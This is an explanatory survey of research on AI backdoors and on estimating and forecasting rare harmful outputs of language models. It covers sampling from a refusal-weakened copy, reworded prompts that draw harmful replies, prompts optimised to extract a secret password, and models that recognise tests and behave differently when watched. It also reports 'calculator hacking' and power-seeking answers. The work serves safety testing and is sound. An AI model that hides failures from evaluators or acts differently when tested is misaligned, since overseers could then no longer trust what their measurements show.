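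These backdoors also limit our ability to certify that a model is robust. Suppose an efficient check approved every honest model from some robust training method and rejected every model with adversarial examples. It would distinguish honest models from backdoored ones, which is impossible if that training method allows an undetectable backdoor. A user can still try to disable a trigger without detecting it, for example by adding noise to every input. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this can work if the user knows how large the trigger's changes can be, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a larger trigger.

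An attacker who can only tamper with training examples has less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training data. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a working trigger detector. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way either. Kaneko's experiments on four language models were consistent with this. Attacker and defender both succeeded with enough examples when the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, and neither did better than chance when it depended on a cryptographically hard rule.

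This doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attackers tamper with the random numbers or the model itself. Kaneko's defender also needs representative examples of triggered inputs, which access to the model's weights doesn't automatically provide. If triggers are rare, the defender may have none until someone uses the backdoor.

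## Estimating how often a language model gives a rare output

A prompt that makes a language model misbehave once may not do so the next time. The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to these probabilities. The *elicitation probability* is the chance that a given prompt produces a specified behaviour when the model's output is sampled this way.

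The probability of failure in use is the average of these elicitation probabilities, weighted by how often users send each prompt. A rate of one in a million can therefore mean that one prompt in a million fails every time, or that every prompt fails once in a million replies. In the first case, a tester has to find the failing prompt. In the second, any prompt will do, but the tester has to send it many times.

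### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Many safety tests sample only one or a few replies per prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues measured how much this can miss. They used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, such as one for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, and added no jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's safety training).

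Five models trained to refuse such requests answered each one first with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and then 10,000 times with random sampling. Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 1, and replies that scored at least 0.75 counted as harmful. One reply that scored 0.75 warned that making a fake passport is illegal, then gave general steps for making one.

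| Model | Requests with a harmful reply under greedy decoding | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B's count rose from about five requests to about 230. These figures are shares of requests, not of replies, so a request with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of counting towards the right-hand column, even though someone who asked once would almost certainly get a refusal. The ranking of the models also depends on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 replies per request, and less safe after that.

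### Sampling from a less safe copy

Drawing 10,000 replies to each of 313 requests means generating more than three million replies per model. Angell and colleagues reduced this number with importance sampling. Their proposal distribution is a copy of the model under test (the target), altered to refuse less often.

To make the copy, they ran the target on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. The difference between the average activations for the two sets of prompts gives a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of each activation along this direction makes refusals less likely without retraining.

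The weight of a reply is the target's probability of writing it divided by the copy's probability of writing it. Anyone with access to both models can calculate the weight by multiplying the probability ratios for each token.

Suppose the target opens with a willing phrase once in 10,000 replies and always complies afterwards. The altered copy opens this way half the time, and the two models then continue identically. Each harmful reply from the copy therefore has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 replies from the copy, the tester expects 250 harmful ones, for an estimate of 250 × 0.0002/500, or one in 10,000. The relative error is about 4.5%. Plain sampling would need 5 million replies to reach the same relative error.

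In practice the two models differ slightly at every token, and these differences compound. If each token's ratio varies by about 20% at random, then over 200 tokens a few replies end up with nearly all the weight. The tester then needs about 3,000 times as many samples as with equal weights. Angell and colleagues limited this effect in two ways:

- **Switching.** The altered copy writes only the first part of the reply and the target writes the rest. The target's own tokens have a ratio of exactly 1, so they add no variation. With a switch after 20 tokens, the factor of 3,000 in the example falls to about 2. This helps only if a reply that starts to comply tends to continue that way.
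- **Mixing.** At each step, the software draws from a blend of the two models' probabilities. If the target's share of the blend is 20%, every token keeps at least a fifth of its target probability, so no token's ratio can exceed 5. The blend also ensures that the proposal can produce every reply the target could give.

The tester has to choose the switching point, the share of the blend and the strength of the alteration. A stronger alteration produces more harmful replies, but also more replies that the target would hardly ever write. The researchers chose these settings with a version of the cross-entropy method, based on replies sampled under many random settings. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings, then applied them to all the requests.

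With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 plain samples. The researchers report that the method was 10 to 20 times more efficient overall, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. They also tested harmless but leading questions that might draw out flattery or invented facts, and the advantage over plain sampling was greatest where the behaviour was rarest.

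This is good evidence for probabilities down to about one in 1,000, but the check becomes weak below that. At one in 10,000, the plain estimate is based on about one harmful reply. The comparison also leaves out every request for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful reply. For one request, the method put Phi-4's probability at 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by plain sampling in practice. The target may also have a way of complying that the altered copy almost never uses. The estimate would then be too low without any sign of a problem, as in the earlier example with 20 random bits.

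The method also needs the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. They describe how to extend the method to long reasoning and conversations, but every extra token the copy writes makes the importance weights more uneven.

### A small change of wording

An elicitation probability applies only to the exact wording of a prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. Rewording a request often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful rewrite raised Phi-4's probability from about one in a million to 19%.

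Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, so the researchers checked the worst rewrites with plain sampling. They drew 100 replies each for 100 of the requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of these requests in the original wording and to 61% in the worst rewrite. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. A very low probability of a harmful reply to one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will refuse the same request in other words.

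### When only the prompt varies

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often a model's next token is one particular target token. They used greedy decoding, so each prompt has one fixed output and the rarity comes entirely from the prompts.

The experiments used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial prompt distributions, such as random English words or random pieces of Python code. Each token in a prompt was drawn independently, so the probability of any prompt is easy to calculate. To learn the true probabilities of output tokens, the researchers ran 4.3 billion random prompts per model and distribution, then picked target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 model runs, too few for plain sampling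 to be useful.

Two of their methods search for prompts that produce the target token and then reweight the results:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) calculates how much each possible token in each position would raise the target token's score, and makes the helpful ones more likely. It treats the positions separately, so it would struggle with a target that appears only when the last two tokens of the prompt match.
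- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through the prompts. It changes one token at a time and favours changes that raise the score, so it can find such combinations.

If neither search meets a prompt that produces the target, the estimate is zero.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) doesn't need to find such a prompt. Just before the final step, the network has turned the prompt into a list of 512 numbers, from which it calculates the score of every possible next token. QLD works on these lists:

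1. Run about 65,000 random prompts and record the list for each.
2. Find the direction in which the smallest change, relative to the usual variation, would produce the target token.
3. Split each list into a part along this direction and a remainder.
4. Combine every part with every remainder, which gives 4.3 billion artificial lists, and calculate the share that produce the target. (A sorting trick avoids going through all of them.)

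For example, suppose the target token appears only when both the part and the remainder are unusual, and each is unusual in one prompt in 1,000. Among 65,000 prompts, about 65 have an unusual part and about 65 have an unusual remainder, but probably none has both. Combining every part with every remainder produces about 65 × 65 = 4,225 artificial lists with both, or one in a million of all the combined lists.

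This answer is right only if the part and the remainder are independent. If they are never unusual in the same prompt, the true probability is zero, and if they are always unusual together, it is one in 1,000. QLD rescales the numbers so that the part and the remainder are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still take extreme values together. Wu and Hilton found that larger samples improved QLD only up to a point, and attributed the remaining error to the independence assumption. Recombination also doesn't help if the target depends on the part or the remainder alone.

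On average, both search methods were more accurate than QLD, which was more accurate than always guessing the same constant. Wu and Hilton were still interested in methods like QLD because some outputs are practically impossible to find by search. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen 256-bit hash, so a search would estimate the probability as zero. Treating the hash as random easily gives an estimate of one in 2²⁵⁶.

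### A different ranking without calibration

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object to how this comparison handled estimates of zero. Wu and Hilton measured error using the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, which is undefined when the estimate is zero. They therefore adjusted each method's outputs with a fitted formula before scoring, which turned the zeros into small positive numbers. Fitting the formula required the true probabilities of other target tokens.

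Someone testing a real model doesn't know these probabilities and has to use the raw estimate. The original comparison shows how much information each method's output contains after calibration. The objection is right for a tester who can't calibrate.

Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates with an error measure that stays finite at zero and treats over- and underestimates about equally. They also fixed a bug in the published QLD code that had made the method look less accurate than it was. The table shows the average error for each model size. Lower is better, and the two sets of scores are on different scales.

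| Method | Original scores (1, 2 and 4 layers) | New scores (1, 2 and 4 layers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ITGIS | 1.37, 1.70, 1.92 | 225, 443, 707 |
| MHIS | 1.55, 1.65, 1.48 | 456, 453, 380 |
| QLD | 1.70, 2.09, 2.16 | 67, 54, 47 |
| GA-AMLS | not tested | 17, 51, 28 |

The ranking reverses, and QLD now beats both search methods at every model size. The search methods often returned zero for the rarest targets. The penalty for a zero depends on a constant the researchers had to choose, but the ranking stayed the same when they varied it over four orders of magnitude.

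GA-AMLS, their own method, is closely related to subset simulation. It moves step by step through possible lists of activations, towards those that produce the target token. It came first on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. However, GA-AMLS sometimes gives estimates that are far too low, while QLD tends to overestimate. QLD comes first if the error measure penalizes underestimates much more heavily than overestimates. A tester who wants to rule out a catastrophe might therefore prefer QLD, which is also more than 300 times as fast.

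GA-AMLS only partly avoids the independence problem, because it draws activations from a fitted distribution that treats the rescaled numbers as independent. Parulekar and Liu point out that a tester could replace this distribution with a better one. Like QLD, GA-AMLS can also count lists of activations that no prompt would produce.

The reference probabilities are uncertain too. If an output has a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion prompts produce it only about four times, so the reference value has a relative error of nearly 50%. All of these results come from tiny models, random strings of tokens and single-token outputs. They don't show which method would work best on a large model with realistic prompts.

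### Subset simulation on models behind an interface

Outsiders can send prompts to a commercial model and read its replies, but they can't see its activations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that requires only this kind of access to the model. It applies subset simulation to prompts, so it also needs a prompt distribution and a severity score.

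The distribution of prompts is artificial. RARETRAP draws 200 numbers from a normal distribution and converts them with a fixed formula into 40 points in the embedding space of a second model, the surrogate. An embedding space gives every token a position, and RARETRAP picks the token nearest to each point. It can then vary a prompt by changing the 200 numbers slightly. The procedure doesn't make the 40 tokens form a sentence, so the prompts don't resemble what users write.

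Eshra and colleagues measured two behaviours that waste computing power. The first severity score is the length of the reply, and a failure is a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. The second measures repetition, as

1 − D₂ × D₃ × D₄

where Dₙ is the share of n-token sequences in the reply that are distinct. A failure is a score of at least 0.99. A reply in which only a fifth of the two-, three- and four-token sequences are distinct scores 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992.

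RARETRAP first tries 200 prompts. If at least 20 of them cause a failure, it reports that share and stops. Otherwise it continues to 1,000 prompts and starts subset simulation. For the model GPT-OSS-20B, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 replies had at least 1,425 tokens. RARETRAP generated variations of the prompts for those replies that also produced more than 1,425 tokens, and 18.2% of the new set reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of a reply that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.182, or 1.8%.

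The table shows the estimated probability that each of the 12 models gives a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. The first column of results uses the small model Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate for every model. The second uses the tested model as its own surrogate, except for the two models marked with an asterisk, where the surrogate is Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Model | Common surrogate | Other surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- |
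| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B* | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 30.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.6% | 0.39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | not tested |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.93% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 0.33% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning* | 0.13% | 0.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034% | not tested |

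Many of these failures are common enough for plain sampling. The estimate was at least 10% in 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models, counting both behaviours. The estimate also depends heavily on the surrogate, because a different surrogate produces different prompts and so changes the quantity being measured. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, using a different surrogate changes the estimate by a factor of almost 60. Eshra and colleagues warn that the figures are controlled reference measures and not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

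A common surrogate allows comparisons between models, but comparisons between the two commercial models need care. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a blocked prompt never leads to a long reply, the rate among the remaining prompts is about 0.12%, nearly four times the figure in the table. In almost every long GPT-5.4 reply, hidden reasoning used up the whole token limit, so the user would have received no text. These two models also used their providers' default random sampling, whereas the open-weight models used greedy decoding, so the commercial models' figures reflect both rare prompts and rare samples.

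Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with plain sampling in four cases. In all four, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons cover.

### When the judge errs more often than the model fails

A program can count tokens without error, but deciding whether a reply is harmful requires a judge, whose mistakes can outnumber the real failures. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply once in 100,000 replies, and the judge flags every harmful reply but also one in 1,000 harmless ones. Among 10 million replies, it flags about 100 harmful ones and 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of the flagged replies are false alarms. The estimated failure probability is then about one in 1,000, roughly 100 times too high.

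Missed failures matter much less here. A judge that overlooks a fifth of the harmful replies lowers the estimate by only a fifth.

The tester could try to subtract the false alarms, but to estimate the true rate to within 10%, they would need to know the judge's false-positive rate to within one in a million, or 0.1% of its value. Measuring it that precisely takes about a million false alarms, and therefore about a billion outputs already known to be harmless.

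Checking the flagged outputs again is much easier. The table shows those that remain after a second check that also flags every harmful reply.

| Second check | Harmful outputs | False alarms | Share of false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 10,000 | 99% |
| Human reviewers who wrongly confirm 1% of false alarms | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Second judge with the same error rate and independent mistakes | 100 | 10 | 9% |
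| Second judge that repeats a tenth of the first judge's mistakes | 100 | 1,000 | 91% |

The last two rows differ because separate judges can make the same mistakes, just as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed together more often than expected. Two language models may well flag the same harmless replies, in which case the second removes few false alarms. Human reviewers are more likely to make different mistakes, but at one minute per output they would need about 170 hours to read everything the judge flagged. They could instead read a random sample of 1,000 flagged outputs, which would contain about ten harmful replies, enough to estimate the failure probability with a relative error of about 30%.

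Importance sampling reduces the number of outputs to review but makes each false alarm distort the estimate more. In the earlier example, the altered copy refuses half the time and the target refuses almost always, so every refusal has a weight of about 2. If the judge mistakes one refusal among the 500 replies for a harmful reply, the estimate rises by 2/500, or 0.4 percentage points, which is 40 times the true probability. With a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, at least one such mistake would occur in about 22% of these tests. Reviewers can correct most of the error by checking the flagged replies with the largest weights first.

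Judge errors could also inflate the repeated-sampling results. A judge that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" reply for 63% of requests, even if the model always refused. The judge seems to have done better than this, because even if all of Olmo-3-7B's 17.9% were false alarms, spread evenly over the requests, the judge's false-positive rate would be about one in 50,000. That rate would explain at most 18 percentage points of Llama-3.1-8B's 74-point increase, provided the judge errs equally often on both models. Most of the increase for Llama-3.1-8B is therefore probably real, but the figure for Olmo-3-7B is much less certain.

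Rechecking flagged outputs can't reveal failures the judge never flags. Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that escapes detection. To look for such failures, reviewers have to read outputs the judge has passed. By the rule of three, they would need to read 300,000 of these without finding a failure to show that fewer than one in 100,000 passed outputs is a failure.

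## Forecasting failures at deployment scale from a small evaluation

A developer may have to decide whether to release a model that will receive many millions of prompts after testing it on only 1,000. If none of the 1,000 replies was harmful, the rule of three limits the average failure rate to about 0.3%, which is too loose to be useful at that scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from the same prompts by measuring each one's elicitation probability, the chance that it draws a harmful reply. A prompt that draws a harmful reply once in 10,000 samples and one that does so once in a billion both look safe if the tester samples each only once. The tester can use the elicitation probabilities to measure how fast the highest ones rise as the number of prompts grows, then extrapolate to deployment scale.

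### Which risks to forecast

Suppose users will send n queries (prompts) with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the largest of these probabilities. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one reply shows the behaviour when each query gets a single reply:

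1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The aggregate risk can be high even if each query looks safe. If each of 100,000 queries independently has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

### A line through the ten highest scores

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in random samples. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three types of distribution. In the far upper tail of one of these, the Gumbel distribution, each fixed increase in a value divides the chance of exceeding it by the same factor, so the logarithm of that chance falls in a straight line.

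Probabilities can't follow such a line directly because they stop at 1. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each elicitation probability p to a score with no upper limit:

ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, and one half has 0.37. The forecast, which they call the Gumbel-tail method, then takes four steps:

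1. Measure the elicitation probabilities of m evaluation queries, convert them to scores and keep the ten highest.
2. Estimate the share of all queries that score at least as high as each of these. For the third highest of 1,000, the share is 3 in 1,000.
3. Fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b, to the ten points by least squares.
4. Find the score that only one query in n exceeds by setting the share to 1/n, which gives Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

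(The paper prints log n − b in the last formula, which is a sign error.)

For example, suppose the fitted line has a = −4 and b = −15.79.

| Queries (n) | Score that one query in n exceeds | Elicitation probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | −1.07 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.49 | 0.19 |

In an evaluation of 1,000 queries, the most dangerous query would typically have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply. Among 100,000 queries, the most dangerous is forecast to have about a one-in-20 chance. On this trend line, sending 16 times as many queries replaces the highest probability with its square root. The chance of at least one harmful reply across all 100,000 queries is higher still, at about 28%, because many slightly less dangerous queries add to it.

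The straight line is partly a guess. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel distribution by analogy with the regular way language models improve during training. Even if that choice is correct, the line may not be straight over the range that matters. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that the maximum of normally distributed scores also approaches a Gumbel distribution, but the logarithm of the scores' tail probability keeps curving downwards.

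### Tests on up to 90,000 queries

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They mostly measured the probability that a model would answer with one particular sentence, which takes a single calculation instead of thousands of samples. They then drew evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models, each before and after safety training.

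The baseline was a log-normal forecast. It fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest, so the shape of its tail depends mostly on ordinary queries.

| Measure | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical error, all evaluation sizes | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Typical error, 100 evaluation queries | factor of 105 | factor of 260 |
| Typical error, 1,000 evaluation queries | factor of 22 | factor of 210 |
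| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The typical errors here are averages on a logarithmic scale. The Gumbel-tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. A developer would not know in advance whether their forecast was in the 72% or the 28%.

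Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is, so the Gumbel-tail method's lower rate of underestimates (34%, against 72% for the log-normal forecast) is an advantage. The methods differed even more on behaviour frequency, where the Gumbel-tail method was typically off by a factor of about six and the log-normal forecast by a factor of several thousand.

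The probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence was usually tiny, and a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The average error in the worst-query risk fell to 0.17, and forecasts of whether any query's risk would exceed 50% were right 75% of the time. These probabilities were much larger than those for a fixed sentence, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

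The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer). Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal forecast. They concede that a model's choice between two written options may be weak evidence of how it behaves in open-ended work.

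None of the tests went beyond about three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast means running all the queries. Jones and colleagues think the line should extend to billions of queries, but nobody has tested this.

### Why the forecasts usually run high

Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error (the forecast score minus the highest score that occurs) into several parts. The first is a bias that remains even if the true tail is straight. The ten highest scores scatter randomly around the true line, and because the method predicts the logarithm of the share from the score, this scatter tends to make the fitted line too shallow. A line that is too shallow reaches the deployment level at too high a score.

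The size of this bias depends only on how many scores the tester fits and how much larger the deployment is than the evaluation. In the example with 1,000 evaluation queries and 100,000 in deployment, the average forecast score would be about −0.54 instead of −1.07, which turns a true probability of 5% into a forecast of 18%. For a developer who worries mainly about false reassurance, overestimating the risk is the safer error. The bias is also consistent with the finding that only 34% of the earlier forecasts were too low.

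The second part comes from curvature. The forecast is too high if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, and too low if they do so more slowly. Scores with an upper limit are an extreme case, since the line continues past the limit.

Forecasts on real data can be too low or too high. Schwarzer and Niekum scored conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, on several measures, such as turn length and toxicity. The average forecast was too low for one measure and too high for toxicity, where the error was about three times the bias expected for a straight tail. A correction that works for one behaviour may therefore worsen the forecast for another.

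### Failure modes missing from the evaluation

The third part of the error, the occupancy term, can make a forecast far too low. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that makes the model comply half the time. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the evaluation contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and a line through them might predict a worst-query risk of 5% when the true figure is at least 50%.

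Adjusting the line can't fix this, because the evaluation gives the same results whether or not the trick exists. The importance-sampling example with 20 random bits had the same problem.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. Their training method repeatedly splits a pool of prompts at random into a small evaluation set and a larger deployment set. It fits the line to the evaluation set, compares it with the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the squared difference, which they call the forecastability loss.

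The forecasts were usually too high, so the simplest version of this method often made models more predictable by raising their actual risk closer to the forecast. The researchers therefore blocked every adjustment that would raise the risk on an individual prompt.

They tried the method in two small settings:

- **A password game.** A language model with 0.6 billion parameters had to keep a one-word password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised to extract it, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts rarely contained one and a deployment set of 891 contained about three. On passwords the model had not seen in training, the typical forecast error fell from a factor of about 57 to a factor of 1.8.
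- **A grid world.** A simulated agent had to cross an 8 × 8 grid, and about 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps. The squared forecast error fell to about a fourteenth. Simply training the agent to perform better on the same layouts did equally well, but a further statistical correction then helped the new method more.

In the password game, training the model directly not to leak made it as safe as the new method did, but changed its behaviour on ordinary conversations more than 100 times as much. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the typical forecast error fell only from a factor of about 12 to 9, in just three runs.

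The test passwords were new, but the attacks used the same type of optimised prompt as the training pool. The results therefore support the method only for rare failure modes that the developer already has examples of, not for undiscovered ones, where the forecast is most misleading.

### Replaying real conversations through a new model

For failures that are rare but not extremely rare, a developer with enough traffic can measure the rate without extrapolating. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how the AI company OpenAI does this. Deployment simulation works as follows:

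1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new, unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use a language model as the judge to count the known kinds.
4. Treat the share of replies that show each kind as the forecast for the new model.
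5. After release, apply the same judge to real traffic and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. Its predictions had a median error of a factor of 1.5.

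The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the existing tests did so in 7 (54%).

The contrast is less sharp than it looks. Three of the existing tests' six misses were ties, because no model failed any of the prompts about extremism. Nine of the 13 cases also come from releases that the researchers analysed retrospectively. Across all 27 cases, including small changes, the existing tests scored 16 and the other method scored 20.

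**Preregistered comparisons.** For GPT-5.4, the researchers published their hypotheses and a first set of forecasts before the release. They revised the forecasts afterwards, but before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the observed counts.

One hypothesis was that the simulation would be more accurate than a forecast that reuses the previous model's rates. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66), so this hypothesis failed. The other hypothesis was that the simulation would be more accurate than estimates from the existing tests, and it was, in six of nine categories and on average (p = 0.047). However, the researchers don't treat this success as confirmatory because they corrected a mistake in those estimates after seeing the results.

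Williams and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the similarity between GPT-5.4 and its predecessor, which makes a forecast of "no change" hard to beat. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation had a smaller error than that forecast in 8. This is encouraging, but a developer can't tell before release which categories will change that much.

The simulation's largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from the previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been much more accurate.

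To find the cause of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real rates, so any difference must come from the simulated environment rather than a change in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Williams and colleagues suspect that their software generated replies differently from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. Tool use remains harder to reproduce, because web pages and files change, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. For coding agents, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge shown one real and one simulated run mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6%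 of the time. After the imitating model got access to the original run, the code and past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to chance.

OpenAI says the simulation can't measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A behaviour just below that limit would still appear about 5,000 times in a billion messages. The limit for discovering a new kind of misbehaviour is higher, about one in 35,000, and holds only if the search catches every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample. The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real traffic. It would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release if it had been run on the earlier simulated data, but this is a single, fairly common behaviour.

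Deployment simulation therefore leaves out the very rare failures that the Gumbel-tail method is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues suggest estimating the rates of these failures with a form of importance sampling.

### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the company also tried the method with 100,000 chats from WildChat, which people had agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using the WildChat forecasts, the company picked the better of two models 64% of the time.

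Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour as for the rest, because those six involve tools and long tasks, which are mostly absent from short chats recorded years ago. With 100,000 conversations, a single observed case corresponds to a rate of 0.001%, so the public test can't measure anything rarer.

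At OpenAI, judges can also read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't. Hiding that reasoning from the judges increased the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

### Models that recognise tests

A forecast also fails if the model behaves differently during the evaluation, as it may if it has evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in one in 1,000 replies when it doesn't recognise a test, never misbehaves when it does, and recognises 99.9% of tests. The evaluation will show a rate of one in a million, and adding more queries of the same kind will make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

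Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave whole conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment and for thoughts about how someone might check or grade its work.

| Conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions being tested | Reasoning about oversight |
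| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| Capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29% |

The 5% for real use is largely false alarms, such as users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The format of the traditional tests, such as exam-style questions, made them easy to spot.

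This is good evidence that replayed conversations avoid the obvious signs of a test. It is weaker evidence that a model can't tell them from real use, because two sets of conversations can have the same average rate and still differ in ways a more capable model would notice. The last two columns also depend on the model writing its suspicions down.

### Changed users and adaptive attackers

Every forecast in this section assumes that future queries resemble past ones. But users may bring new kinds of work to a more capable model, or ask for different things once it has a new tool. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next, though updates to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation. They recommend replaying the most recent conversations. They tested only four closely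 related models, so their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in abilities.

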